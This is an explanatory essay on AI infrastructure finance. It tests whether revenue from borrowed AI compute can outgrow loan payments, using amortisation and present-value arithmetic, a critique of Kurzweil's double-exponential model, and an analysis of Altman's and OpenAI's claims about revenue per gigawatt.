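# Whether the value of AI computing grows faster than the interest on the money that pays for it

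## What it means for growth to outpace interest

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) and their suppliers borrow heavily to build data centres and fill them with chips. They expect the computing power they buy, and the income it earns, to compound faster than the interest on the debt. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* described the boom in 2025 as a series of bets on exponential growth in the technology, the demand for it, and the supply of chips, power and data. Some people go further and call the growth "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself keeps growing.

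*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a 2026 deal that shows the plan in a fairly simple form. Investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company created for this one transaction. The company uses the money to buy racks of Google's AI chips and leases them for five years to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans, and the racks serve as collateral if Anthropic stops paying. Anthropic counts on income from its customers to make the payments.

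Anthropic is paying for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The industry often measures compute by the electrical power of the data centres that supply it, and this deal covers more than one gigawatt. Anthropic can use the compute for inference, which runs a finished model for users and brings in revenue at once, or for training, which builds a new model and brings in revenue only later, if that model sells.

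Buying the racks is capital spending, which means spending money now on equipment that will work for years. The racks lose value over those years as they wear and as better chips appear, and accountants call this loss depreciation. Lenders charge interest on the money they provide, and shareholders want a higher return than lenders because they take the first losses. The cost of capital is the average yearly return the two groups require, weighted by how much each provides. A project that raises three quarters of its money from lenders at 7% and the rest from shareholders who want 15% has a cost of capital of 9%.

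### Three shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in every equal period, so its doubling time is constant. Its percentage growth rate never changes, though people often say the growth is accelerating because the curve gets steeper on an ordinary graph. An unpaid debt also grows this way, and at 7% a year it doubles about every ten years.

In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought he saw this pattern in long-run data on technology. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In the table below, the first doubling takes two years in every row.

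| Shape | Growth rate | First five doubling times (years) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years |
| Double exponential | Doubles every two years | 2, 1.17, 0.83, 0.64, 0.53 | 6.9 years |
| Hyperbolic | Doubles whenever the quantity doubles | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Just under 4 years, with infinity at year 4 |

The hyperbolic row follows a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the model, AI systems design faster computers and then run on them, so each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, for a total of four years.

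Ord classifies the shapes by how the speed of growth depends on the size A that the quantity has already reached. Growth is exponential if its speed is proportional to A, double exponential if it is proportional to A log A, and hyperbolic if it is proportional to A raised to any power above one. Double exponential growth seems like a narrow special case in this scheme, because A log A is only slightly larger than A. But Ord argues that growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity is the ordinary result once the model includes the time taken by each round of improvement, such as designing a chip or training an AI model. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so the curve never reaches infinity.

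Growth can be faster than exponential in different ways. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Because its growth rate rises linearly, it eventually overtakes any exponential but still grows more slowly than a double exponential. A few years of data can't settle which kind of curve growth is following. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, a study of runaway prices, found that hyperbolic and double exponential curves are practically indistinguishable until close to the date when the hyperbolic curve is supposed to reach infinity.

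The shape of the growth curve for AI capability (what a model can do, as measured by tests or completed tasks) also depends on the scale used. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Debts are in dollars, so capability has to be converted into dollars before anyone can compare the two.

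### What a loan costs each year

A company's revenue can grow at a higher rate than the interest on its debt and still be too small to cover that interest, because the growth rate is a percentage of last year's revenue and the interest rate is a percentage of the debt. Suppose an AI company has $1 million of revenue, growing by 200% a year, and $1 billion of debt at 7%. Its revenue would rise to $3 million in a year in which it owes $70 million in interest, and it would also have to repay the $1 billion. The test for a loan is whether the income from the next dollar of compute covers repaying that dollar with interest.

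There is a standard formula for this. A lender who advances a sum P at a yearly interest rate r, and collects the same payment at the end of each of n years, breaks even if the payments add up to P once each has been discounted to today's value. Solving for the payment gives

payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Payments on fixed-rate mortgages follow the same formula. A loan of about $1 billion is realistic for AI chips. BCR Publishing's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp* reports that Lambda, which rents out chips, borrowed $926 million in August 2026 and must repay all of it by the end of 2030.

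A borrower who buys $1 billion of chips and repays the loan in equal annual payments over five years would owe $200 million a year with no interest. At 7% the payment is about $244 million, and at 15% about $298 million. So the interest rate can more than double while the payment rises by only 22%. At 7%, the first year's payment consists of $70 million in interest and $174 million in repayment. Over the five years, the borrower pays $1.22 billion, including $219 million in interest.

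The number of years matters at least as much as the rate, as a table of yearly payments on $1 billion makes plain.

| Years to repay | No interest | 7% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $333 million | $381 million | $438 million |
| 4 | $250 million | $295 million | $350 million |
| 5 | $200 million | $244 million | $298 million |
| 6 | $167 million | $210 million | $264 million |

If the chips earn money for four years instead of five, the borrower needs about as much each year as if the interest rate had risen from 7% to 15%. The interest rate matters more for buildings, which are paid off over a longer period. A 30-year loan of $1 billion at 7% costs $81 million a year, against $33 million with no interest, so over half of the total paid is interest. With short-lived equipment, most of the money goes to repaying the amount borrowed. Large technology companies expect their equipment to be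 short-lived, and they write off servers over five to six years, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026).

If the company with $1 million of revenue grows 200% a year for the full five years, its annual revenue will be 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 million dollars. That totals $363 million before paying for electricity or staff, while the loan payments total $1.22 billion. Revenue roughly equals one payment in the fifth year and would triple in the sixth, but the last payment is due before then.

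*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) proposes a payback condition for AI infrastructure that puts the same requirement in terms of depreciation: each year's AI revenue must at least equal the capital spending divided by the useful life, plus running costs, plus the cost of capital times the capital invested. For the $1 billion of chips at 7%, leaving running costs aside, the first year's charge is $270 million, made up of $200 million for depreciation and $70 million for the cost of capital. The charge falls to $214 million in the fifth year because less capital remains invested as the chips depreciate. Discounted at 7%, the five charges have the same present value as five equal annual payments of $244 million.

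Lenders want a project to generate more cash than it needs for its debt payments. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, explain that the debt ratio lenders care about most is the cash a project generates divided by the interest and principal it owes in the same period. For chip loans that Nvidia backs, banks look for a ratio of at least 1.3, and they typically lend 70 to 80% of the value of the hardware. On $1 billion of chips, a five-year loan of $750 million at 7% would require payments of $183 million a year, so the bank would want the project to generate about $238 million a year in cash. Revenue growth affects the ratio only through the cash it brings in.

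### The return on the next dollar

A company can pass this test on its compute as a whole even if the compute it is about to buy would fail. For example, a company might own $1 billion of chips that earn $500 million a year after running costs. It borrows $5 billion to buy more chips, and its income grows 200%, to $1.5 billion. The average return on all $6 billion of chips is 25% a year, just above the 24.4% a year needed to repay a five-year loan at 7%. But the new chips added only $1 billion of income, so their return, called the marginal return, is 20%. Their income falls about $220 million a year short of the loan payments, and the company has to cover the gap with income from the old chips.

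The link between the two returns is the elasticity of revenue to compute, meaning the percentage rise in revenue that goes with a 1% rise in compute:

marginal return = elasticity × average return

If running costs are a fixed share of revenue and the price of compute doesn't change, the elasticity in this example is about 0.6, and the last dollar the company spent earns only about 15%. New compute would earn as much as old compute if the elasticity were one, and more if it were higher.

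Most published figures on what AI hardware earns are averages. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, rented out on demand at current prices, brings in far more in one year than its purchase price and a year's running costs combined. At that rent, a buyer could repay a loan for the rack in less than five years. But the rent reflects today's scarcity, and a large number of additional racks would earn as much only if they did not push the rent down.

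There are arguments that the marginal return is above the average and arguments that it is below. Epoch AI argues that extra compute can be worth more than the compute before it, because a developer can use it both to run more copies of a model and to train a better one. In Epoch AI's formula, output is proportional to inference compute times training compute raised to a power c, which Epoch AI estimates at around 1, with much uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. The argument assumes fixed prices, and it works only over a limited range, since at some point more training can no longer make up for less inference.

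Microsoft researchers St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues describe the opposite case in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026). When the slowest requests to an online service take too long, operators usually add machines. With AI models, the new machines help very few requests, much of the hardware is underused, and the delays persist. In the traffic the researchers studied, sorting requests by length before serving them roughly halved the number of chips needed. They also note that the price of AI output of a given quality keeps falling, so costs have to fall at least as fast to maintain the return. The elasticity of output can therefore be well above one while the elasticity of revenue, the money that repays lenders, is below one.

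Some spending can be sensible even if it brings in no additional income. Wang and Chen observe that the big cloud companies invest partly because a company that held back might lose customers to a rival that kept investing. The return on such spending is the loss it prevents, which growth figures don't show.

A firm's growth can also differ from the return on each asset it owns. Zhang and colleagues followed individual AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Over a leading model's first year, the market's paid revenue grew about twelvefold, but the revenue of the typical leading model still on sale at the end of that year was down 8%. The growth had gone to newer models. OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most, and its revenue has grown faster than that of the biggest developers, so the exact figures will not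 apply to the whole industry. Still, a developer in such a market can report rapid growth while revenue from each model it has built stays flat or falls, because the growth comes from new models, which it has to pay to build.

### What a growing income is worth today

The payment formula assumes level payments. The income that is supposed to cover them may rise or fall, and to compare the two one needs present value: what a future sum is worth today, given that money could earn a return r in the meantime. An income that starts at C a year from now and then grows at a yearly rate g, for n years in all, has a present value of

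C / (r − g) × (1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^n)

The formula still works when growth exceeds the discount rate, because the income stops after n years. If g equals r, the value is n × C / (1 + r). To recover the $1 billion spent on chips over five years at 7%, a level income must be $244 million a year. If the income grows by 20% a year, $168 million in the first year is enough. If it shrinks by 20% a year, as it might when better chips drive down the rent on old ones, the chips must earn $352 million in the first year. Here g is the growth rate of income from this batch of chips, not the growth rate of the company that owns them or of the AI market.

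People who value a whole company often assume its income will continue forever. As long as g is below r, the formula then simplifies to C / (r − g). Ivo Welch's textbook chapter *Stock and Bond Valuation* uses the example of a payment of $2 next year that grows by 5% each year. At a discount rate of 10%, the payments are worth $40 in total today. The chapter then raises the growth rate to 15%. The first payment is still worth $1.82 today, but the second is worth $1.90 and the third $1.99. Every later payment is worth more than the one before it, so the sum has no limit. Welch calls this result nonsensical because "nothing in this world is worth an infinite amount of money".

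Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. If it tripled every year, it would reach $34 trillion after six years, more than the United States economy produced in 2025.

So growth above the discount rate has to be temporary, and the price a buyer should pay depends largely on how many years it lasts. Discounted at 10%, an income that starts at $1 million, grows by 30% a year until the fifth payment and then stays level forever is worth about $24 million. If the growth continues until the tenth payment, the income is worth about $62 million, even though the first five payments are the same. Growth may stop exceeding the discount rate because growth slows, or because the discount rate rises if investors who expect to be much richer soon demand more interest for lending today.

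## The original argument for double exponential growth

The best-known argument for double exponential growth in computing is Ray Kurzweil's. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line bent upwards. By his reckoning, speed per dollar took three years to double in the period from 1910 to 1950, two years from then until 1966, and only one year by 2001.

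Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of this graph. Electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes and single transistors came before integrated circuits. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then levels off as the method reaches its limits. By then a successor is usually already used in some niche, as transistors were in portable radios around 1960. So he expected the overall trend to continue after Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen by 2019.

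The researcher Ilkka Tuomi doubts that the historical data can support so strong a conclusion. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, he argues that Moore's original point concerned the cheapest way to manufacture chips, and that later writers stretched it to cover processor speed, the economics of computing and even social development. In *The Pessimist*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes Tuomi's complaint that most discussions of the law are historically inaccurate and go far beyond the evidence. Kurzweil responds to doubts of this kind in the 2001 essay and again in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004). He argues that Moore's law is only one episode in a longer trend, and that the right measure is speed per dollar. This answers the complaint about transistor counts, but the bend in his line still depends on how slow growth was before 1950, and therefore on which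 early machines count as famous.

The bend is also gentler than the phrase "double exponential" suggests. Kurzweil fitted this formula to the machines, where S is calculations per second for $1,000:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00)

The doubling time in this formula is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. The number of doublings per year rises exponentially, but that number takes 57 years to double.

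### The derivation

Kurzweil also offers a model of why the growth rate should rise. The clearest version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge:

V = c1 W

He also assumes that people use computers to design better computers, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

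dW/dt = c2 V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1 c2 W, and the solution is

W = W0 e^(c1 c2 t)

The growth rate is c1 c2, a constant. So the feedback people usually have in mind, in which better computers help build better computers, produces only ordinary exponential growth in this model.

To get more, Kurzweil brings in N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially:

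N = c3 e^(c4 t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing that the money buys, which is N times V:

dW/dt = c2 N V = c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t) W

Dividing by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t), which rises exponentially. Integrating over time gives the double exponential:

W = W0 exp((c1 c2 c3 / c4) e^(c4 t))

The 2001 essay has an earlier version of this derivation that contains a mistake. The exponent in its final formula, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), grows with the square of time. V therefore grows faster than exponentially, but its growth rate rises only linearly, so the growth isn't double exponential.

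### The spending assumption

The growth rate in the corrected model is always proportional to N, so doubling spending doubles the growth rate, and constant spending keeps it constant. The second exponential is just the assumed exponential growth in spending, and a different assumption about spending would give a different growth curve.

| How spending N behaves | Equation for knowledge W | Shape of growth |
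|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | dW/dt proportional to W | Exponential |
| Grows exponentially over time | dW/dt proportional to e^(c4 t) W | Double exponential |
| Rises by a fixed sum each time W doubles | dW/dt proportional to W log W | Double exponential |
| Rises in proportion to W | dW/dt proportional to W² | Hyperbolic |

Kurzweil does give a reason for spending to grow. In his 2004 statement he describes a feedback loop in which computing becomes more cost-effective and people therefore put more resources into improving it. But then spending depends on progress, and the shape of growth depends on how strongly it responds. If N = kW, the solution is

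W = W0 / (1 − c1 c2 k W0 t)

which reaches infinity when t = 1 / (c1 c2 k W0), much as in Solomonoff's toy model.

In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil considers such hyperbolic equations but rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He prefers an equation with a W log W term, which he justifies by comparing knowledge to a network of n users, whose value he puts at n log n. Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, had put that value at n², but a W² term would lead to infinite knowledge again. Kurzweil also chooses the logarithm because the trends to date look double exponential. That is a fair way to choose an equation, but it means the equation isn't independent evidence for the trend.

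This model is not much help to a company that wants to borrow money for chips, because the company is deciding whether to add to N and the model takes the growth of N as given. It doesn't include income, interest or a point at which spending stops being worthwhile. V is computing speed per dollar, and a rise in V is good for a buyer of computers but may be bad for someone who already owns some and rents them out. If lenders decide one year that they have lent enough, c4 drops to zero and growth becomes exponential again. That growth might still be fast enough to pay the interest, but showing this would require looking at the income.

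The model also fits badly with Kurzweil's own curve. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's main argument, has yearly spending on computation rising from $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030. In the model, that tenfold increase would make the growth rate ten times higher, but in the curve he fitted to the 49 machines, the growth rate rises by about 36% over 25 years. The two can agree only if extra spending speeds up progress much less than proportionately, and in that case the model leaves out how much it does so, which is what an investor would most want to know.

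### Computing per dollar since 2005

Kurzweil has published some of the evidence against yearly doubling. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is about 13.5 doublings. If they took the 18 years to 2023, where the book's graph ends, each one took about 16 months. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000, and the fitted formula gives about 220,000. Kurzweil still calls the trend the law of accelerating returns, but the graph, which starts in 1939, shows what he now calls a "roughly straight line", which on a logarithmic scale means plain exponential growth.

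Growth has been slower than that for AI chips, the hardware that companies are now borrowing to buy. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). An older Epoch AI study of graphics processors found a doubling time of 2.46 years, or 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. The two studies measure different things, so the newer study's shorter doubling time isn't good evidence that growth is accelerating.

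In the newer figures, performance per dollar improves in jumps. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The second half of this period, taken alone, would suggest that Kurzweil was right about yearly doubling.

Kurzweil's best-known hardware forecast was that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. In the 2001 essay he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. In the 2005 appendix he halved the estimate to 10^16 but kept the date. For the years after 2000 he counted the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, so it is fair to compare his forecast with AI chips.

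By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI. This measure multiplies the number of calculations by the number of bits in each. AI work commonly uses 8-bit calculations, which are low precision, so dividing by eight gives a comparable figure. Two years after the forecast date, $1,000 therefore bought about 1.75 × 10^14 calculations per second. The lower brain estimate is about 57 times that, and the higher one about 114 times. The best value in Epoch AI's data, a Google chip priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, still falls short of the lower estimate by a factor of 22.

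If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2036. Kurzweil argued that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matter, since even a factor of a thousand would delay the date by only about nine years. That holds if computing power per dollar doubles every year or faster. At 49% a year it doubles every 1.7 years, and the delay would be 17 years.

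AI developers have made up for slower progress by spending more. In Epoch AI's figures, spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, measured in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period. The amount of compute sold per quarter therefore rose about 40-fold, or a little over five doublings, four of which came from spending. If Kurzweil's model held for this market, sixteen times the spending should have made performance per dollar improve sixteen times as fast. Nothing close to that has happened so far, though this is a rough test because AI chips are only part of what the world spends on computing and a new chip takes years to design.

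### The promise of $40 trillion

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that investors and official forecasters expect the economy to grow at a constant rate. He gives the example of US social security projections that assumed 3.5% a year for fifty years. He thinks the growth rate will instead double about every ten years. Share prices depend on the income that investors expect, and by his models, investors who expected this would pay three times as much for shares. He put the value of the equity markets at about $20 trillion, so tripling it would make shareholders $40 trillion richer, which is the amount he promises readers at the start of the essay.

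He doesn't give a discount rate, though the answer depends on it. If the growth rate keeps doubling, it eventually passes any fixed discount rate, and the present value has no limit, as in Welch's textbook example. Getting a factor of three requires either counting value only up to some date or letting the discount rate rise, and he mentions neither.

A rough calculation shows how much the stopping date matters. Suppose investors discount future income at 10% a year and price shares for income growing at 3.5% a year forever. If income instead grows at 3.5% a year in the first decade, 7% in the second, 14% in the third, and so on, the first 40 years of income are worth twice the original share price. The first 43 years are worth three times that price, and the first 50 years twenty times. Nearly all of this value comes from income more than thirty years away, so it would do little to help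 a company repay a five-year loan on its chips.

Kurzweil discusses interest only as a way to control inflation. He argues that cheaper technology was already holding prices down, so the high rates set by the US Federal Reserve were "completely unnecessary". He doesn't ask whether people who expected to be several times richer would still lend at the old rates. He expected investors to adopt his view over the next several years and push the market up, but US share prices fell until late 2002.

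*Kurzweilomics* (Kling, 2005) presents a more careful version of the argument. Economists have long wondered why shares have earned so much more than fixed-interest securities. Kling suggests that investors may have consistently underestimated growth because they extrapolate in straight lines, so good news keeps surprising them. If they learned to forecast properly, share prices would jump once and the extra return would mostly disappear. This explanation requires growth to keep beating expectations, and Kling proposed a way to test whether it would.

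### Kling's race between growth and debt

Kling was interested in the whole country's debts, including what the government would owe to pensioners and to patients covered by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. He described a race between economic growth, which Moore's law would speed up, and Medicare spending, which an ageing population would increase. He wrote that the economy would have won if output per person in 2025 was more than five times the 2005 level. Americans would then pay off their debts "the way someone who wins a million-dollar lottery pays off a car loan".

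Kling got to this by applying Kurzweil's claim about technology to productivity. If the rate of innovation doubles every decade, he reasoned, productivity growth should double too. It had been about 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, so it would be 7% in the next decade and 14% in the one after. Output per worker would then be more than seven times as high by 2025, somewhat above his threshold. Kling hoped for this but did not count on it, and he was still uncomfortable with how fast the government was taking on obligations.

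US output per person grew far less than fivefold between 2005 and 2025. DBnomics' *Selected Per Capita Product and Income Series in Current and Chained Dollars* (2025), a copy of official US accounts, lists real gross national product per person as $54,309 in 2005 and a yearly rate of $69,507 in the second quarter of 2025, both in 2017 dollars. That is 1.28 times the 2005 level, or growth of about 1.2% a year. Reaching five times the 2005 level, about $272,000, would have taken growth of 8.4% a year.

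Gross national product includes income that Americans earn abroad, but the more familiar gross domestic product (GDP) leads to the same conclusion. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2024) puts GDP per person at $67,513 in the last quarter of 2023, within about 1% of gross national product per person. GDP per person has not surged since then either, growing by 1.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau.

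When Kling posted his test on Econlib (2005), an economics website, he asked readers how anyone would know that much faster growth was coming until it had almost arrived. The forecast he had derived from Kurzweil, at least, could be checked fairly early, because it implied that growth would average 7% a year in the decade to 2015. Actual growth was far lower, which rules out the timetable. Growth could still accelerate later for other reasons, including recent progress in AI.

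Some of the readers' objections hold up well. Barkley Rosser pointed out that innovation, measured by patents, had been accelerating for decades with little effect on productivity growth, as one would expect if each additional innovation added less. Bernard Yomtov wrote that his computer was many times more powerful than the one he had five years earlier, but that he was not many times more productive. Another reader doubted that the economy would outgrow the debt, since governments had shown that they could borrow faster as the country got richer. Over roughly the two decades of Kling's test, computing power per dollar rose 11,200-fold by Kurzweil's count, while output per person rose 28%.

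## The case that value rises as fast as compute

Cheaper computing did not make the average American much richer between 2005 and 2025, so a company that borrows to buy more of it needs a reason to think the extra computing will produce income. The best-known reason comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, summarized it in a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*.

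Altman claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly training compute, data and inference compute. He adds that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He also claims that linear gains in intelligence have "super-exponential" value to society and the economy. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

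On its own, the logarithmic relationship between compute and intelligence ought to worry an investor. If ten times the compute adds one unit of intelligence, adding two units takes a hundred times the compute, and adding three takes a thousand. The blogger "just a tourist" thinks, in *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, that this is why many users found GPT-5 only a modest improvement in 2025. The post also cites a remark by Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, that if intelligence is the log of compute, whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner. His conclusion follows only if the value of intelligence rises steeply enough to make up for its cost.

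### How steeply value has to rise

Call compute C, intelligence I and value V. Altman's claim about resources is then

I = k ln C

where k is a constant. Suppose that value is exponential in intelligence, with another constant a:

V = exp(aI)

Putting the first equation into the second gives

V = exp(ak ln C) = C^(ak)

The exponential cancels the logarithm, so value is a power of compute. The exponent ak is the elasticity of value with respect to compute, which is the marginal return divided by the average return.

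| Exponent ak | Value after doubling compute | Value after ten times the compute | Return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | Half the average |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | Equal to the average |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 32 times | 1.5 times the average |

If the exponent relating value to compute is below one, value still grows with compute, but each expansion earns less per chip than the last. A company with $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt that multiplies its compute by 9.5 would end up with about $6.4 billion per gigawatt if the exponent is 0.8, and about $15.7 billion if it is 1.2. If the exponent is exactly one, revenue stays at $10 billion per gigawatt, so a company that could pay for its first data centre can also pay for its tenth, as long as chips cost the same.

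A constant exponent also can't turn exponential growth into double exponential growth. If compute grows by a constant percentage each year, any fixed power of it does too. But Altman wrote "super-exponential", which taken literally is a stronger claim. If V = exp(bI²), the elasticity is 2bk² ln C, which keeps rising as compute grows and eventually passes one from any starting point. Value's growth rate would then rise even if compute grew at a constant rate, though value would grow more slowly than a double exponential. Value would have to be something like exp(exp(I)) to grow double exponentially while compute grew at a constant rate.

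The whole argument therefore depends on the claim about value. If value were proportional to intelligence, every tenfold increase in compute would add the same amount, and exponential spending would produce only linear growth in income. Falling costs would not fix this. A tenfold price cut leaves revenue unchanged only if use rises tenfold, and Altman doesn't estimate how much use rises. Better efficiency can also make everyone's existing chips more productive without making another chip a better purchase.

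Altman supports his other two claims with scaling laws and a 150-fold fall in the price per token (a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He gives no measurement for the claim about value. He also means value to everyone, but a lender needs the borrower to earn income. In the same essay, he compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people hardly think about transistor companies. If AI's gains spread as widely, the exponent could be well above one for value to society but below one for OpenAI's revenue.

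### Why a little more reliability might be worth a lot

The main reason to expect a high exponent is that customers pay for finished work, and a model that almost finishes it may be worth nothing. An almost-safe self-driving system is a liability, as "just a tourist" points out, and a trading model slightly below break-even loses money. A coding agent that can handle ten minutes of work is convenient, but one that can handle several hours starts to replace labour.

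Suppose a job takes 100 steps and the model has to get every step right. At 99% reliability per step, it completes 37% of jobs. At 99.9% it completes 90%, and at 99.99% it completes 99%. Suppose a person would do the job for $100, each attempt by the model costs $5 plus $40 for someone to check it, and the person still has to do the job whenever the model fails. At 99% per step, the customer loses about $8 a job by using the model. At 99.9%, the customer saves about $45. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can therefore make the model worth paying for.

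The next tenfold cut in errors adds only about $9 per job, because the model was already completing most of them. Value therefore jumps when the model becomes reliable enough for jobs of a given length, then levels off. Further growth has to come from harder work, such as jobs of 1,000 steps, of which the model completes 37% at 99.9% reliability per step and 90% at 99.99%. If each tenfold cut in errors takes ten times the compute, the exponent stays near one only if jobs ten times as long are worth about ten times as much in total. If jobs of every length are worth the same in total, the exponent falls towards zero. The argument therefore depends on how valuable work is distributed across task lengths, which neither Altman nor just a tourist estimates.

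Revenue has grown in spurts that fit this account. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) write that GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised the company's annualised revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion in 2023. Growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Anthropic more than tripled its annualised revenue in the first quarter of 2026. One explanation they consider is that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025.

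OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their annualised revenue in 2024 and more than quadrupled it in 2025. By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5-fold, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Growth sped up even as the base got larger, which is consistent with accelerating returns. But You and Bye caution that some of the growth is diffusion, meaning more customers take up abilities the models already have. Diffusion slows after a few years, though growth can continue for as long as capability improves if each new level of capability sets off its own wave of adoption.

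### One model, many users

Developers can also sell the same model to many users. A developer may train a model on tens of thousands of chips, but each running copy needs only a few dozen. A $1 billion training run costs $100 per user if ten million people use the model, and $1 per user if a billion do. However, each additional request still needs inference compute, and the developer has to pay for training again when a better model replaces this one.

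In Epoch AI's formula for this effect, output is proportional to inference compute times T^c, where T is training compute. The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies of a given model produce twice as much. The second is that a developer can divide training compute by any factor x and keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x^c. Cutting training compute from T units to one therefore means multiplying inference compute by T^c to keep output the same. Since the one-unit model's output is proportional to its inference compute, the original model's output is proportional to its own inference compute times T^c.

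If a developer splits its total compute C between training and inference in fixed shares, output is proportional to C^(1+c), or about C^2 when c is around 1. The trade-off only has to hold within a range around the split that the developer uses. It must break down eventually, since otherwise a large enough developer could produce a token with less than one calculation.

Epoch AI holds prices fixed, but an industry that produces four times as much will probably have to charge less. Suppose that each 1% cut in price raises the quantity customers buy by about e per cent. Revenue is then proportional to output raised to the power 1 − 1/e, and so

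elasticity of revenue to compute = (1 + c) × (1 − 1/e)

With c = 1, revenue keeps pace with compute if e is 2, which means that halving the price quadruples use. The elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is 0.67 if e is 1.5, and 1.5 if e is 4. Altman has said that lower prices lead to "much more use", but use has to rise enough for revenue to keep pace with compute. The formula also leaves out improvements in quality. A better model may do jobs that no number of copies of the old one could do, and customers may pay more for those jobs.

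### Ten billion dollars per gigawatt

The most direct evidence on the exponent comes from OpenAI's chief financial officer. Friar (2026) writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". The first three columns below are her figures.

| Year | Compute (GW) | Annualised revenue | Revenue per GW | Added revenue per added GW |
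|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion | |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion | About $10.8 billion |

Compute rose 9.5-fold over the two years and revenue about tenfold. The elasticity is the ratio of the logarithms:

ln(10) / ln(9.5) ≈ 1.02

Revenue grew in proportion to compute, at about $10 billion per gigawatt in every year, even as the company tripled in size twice. This is evidence against the idea that returns had already begun to fall, but it doesn't show accelerating returns. The elasticity is slightly above one, but rounding alone could explain the excess. If "0.2" stands for anything between 0.15 and 0.25 gigawatts, the elasticity could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.1. Whether $10 billion is enough depends on what a gigawatt costs each year.

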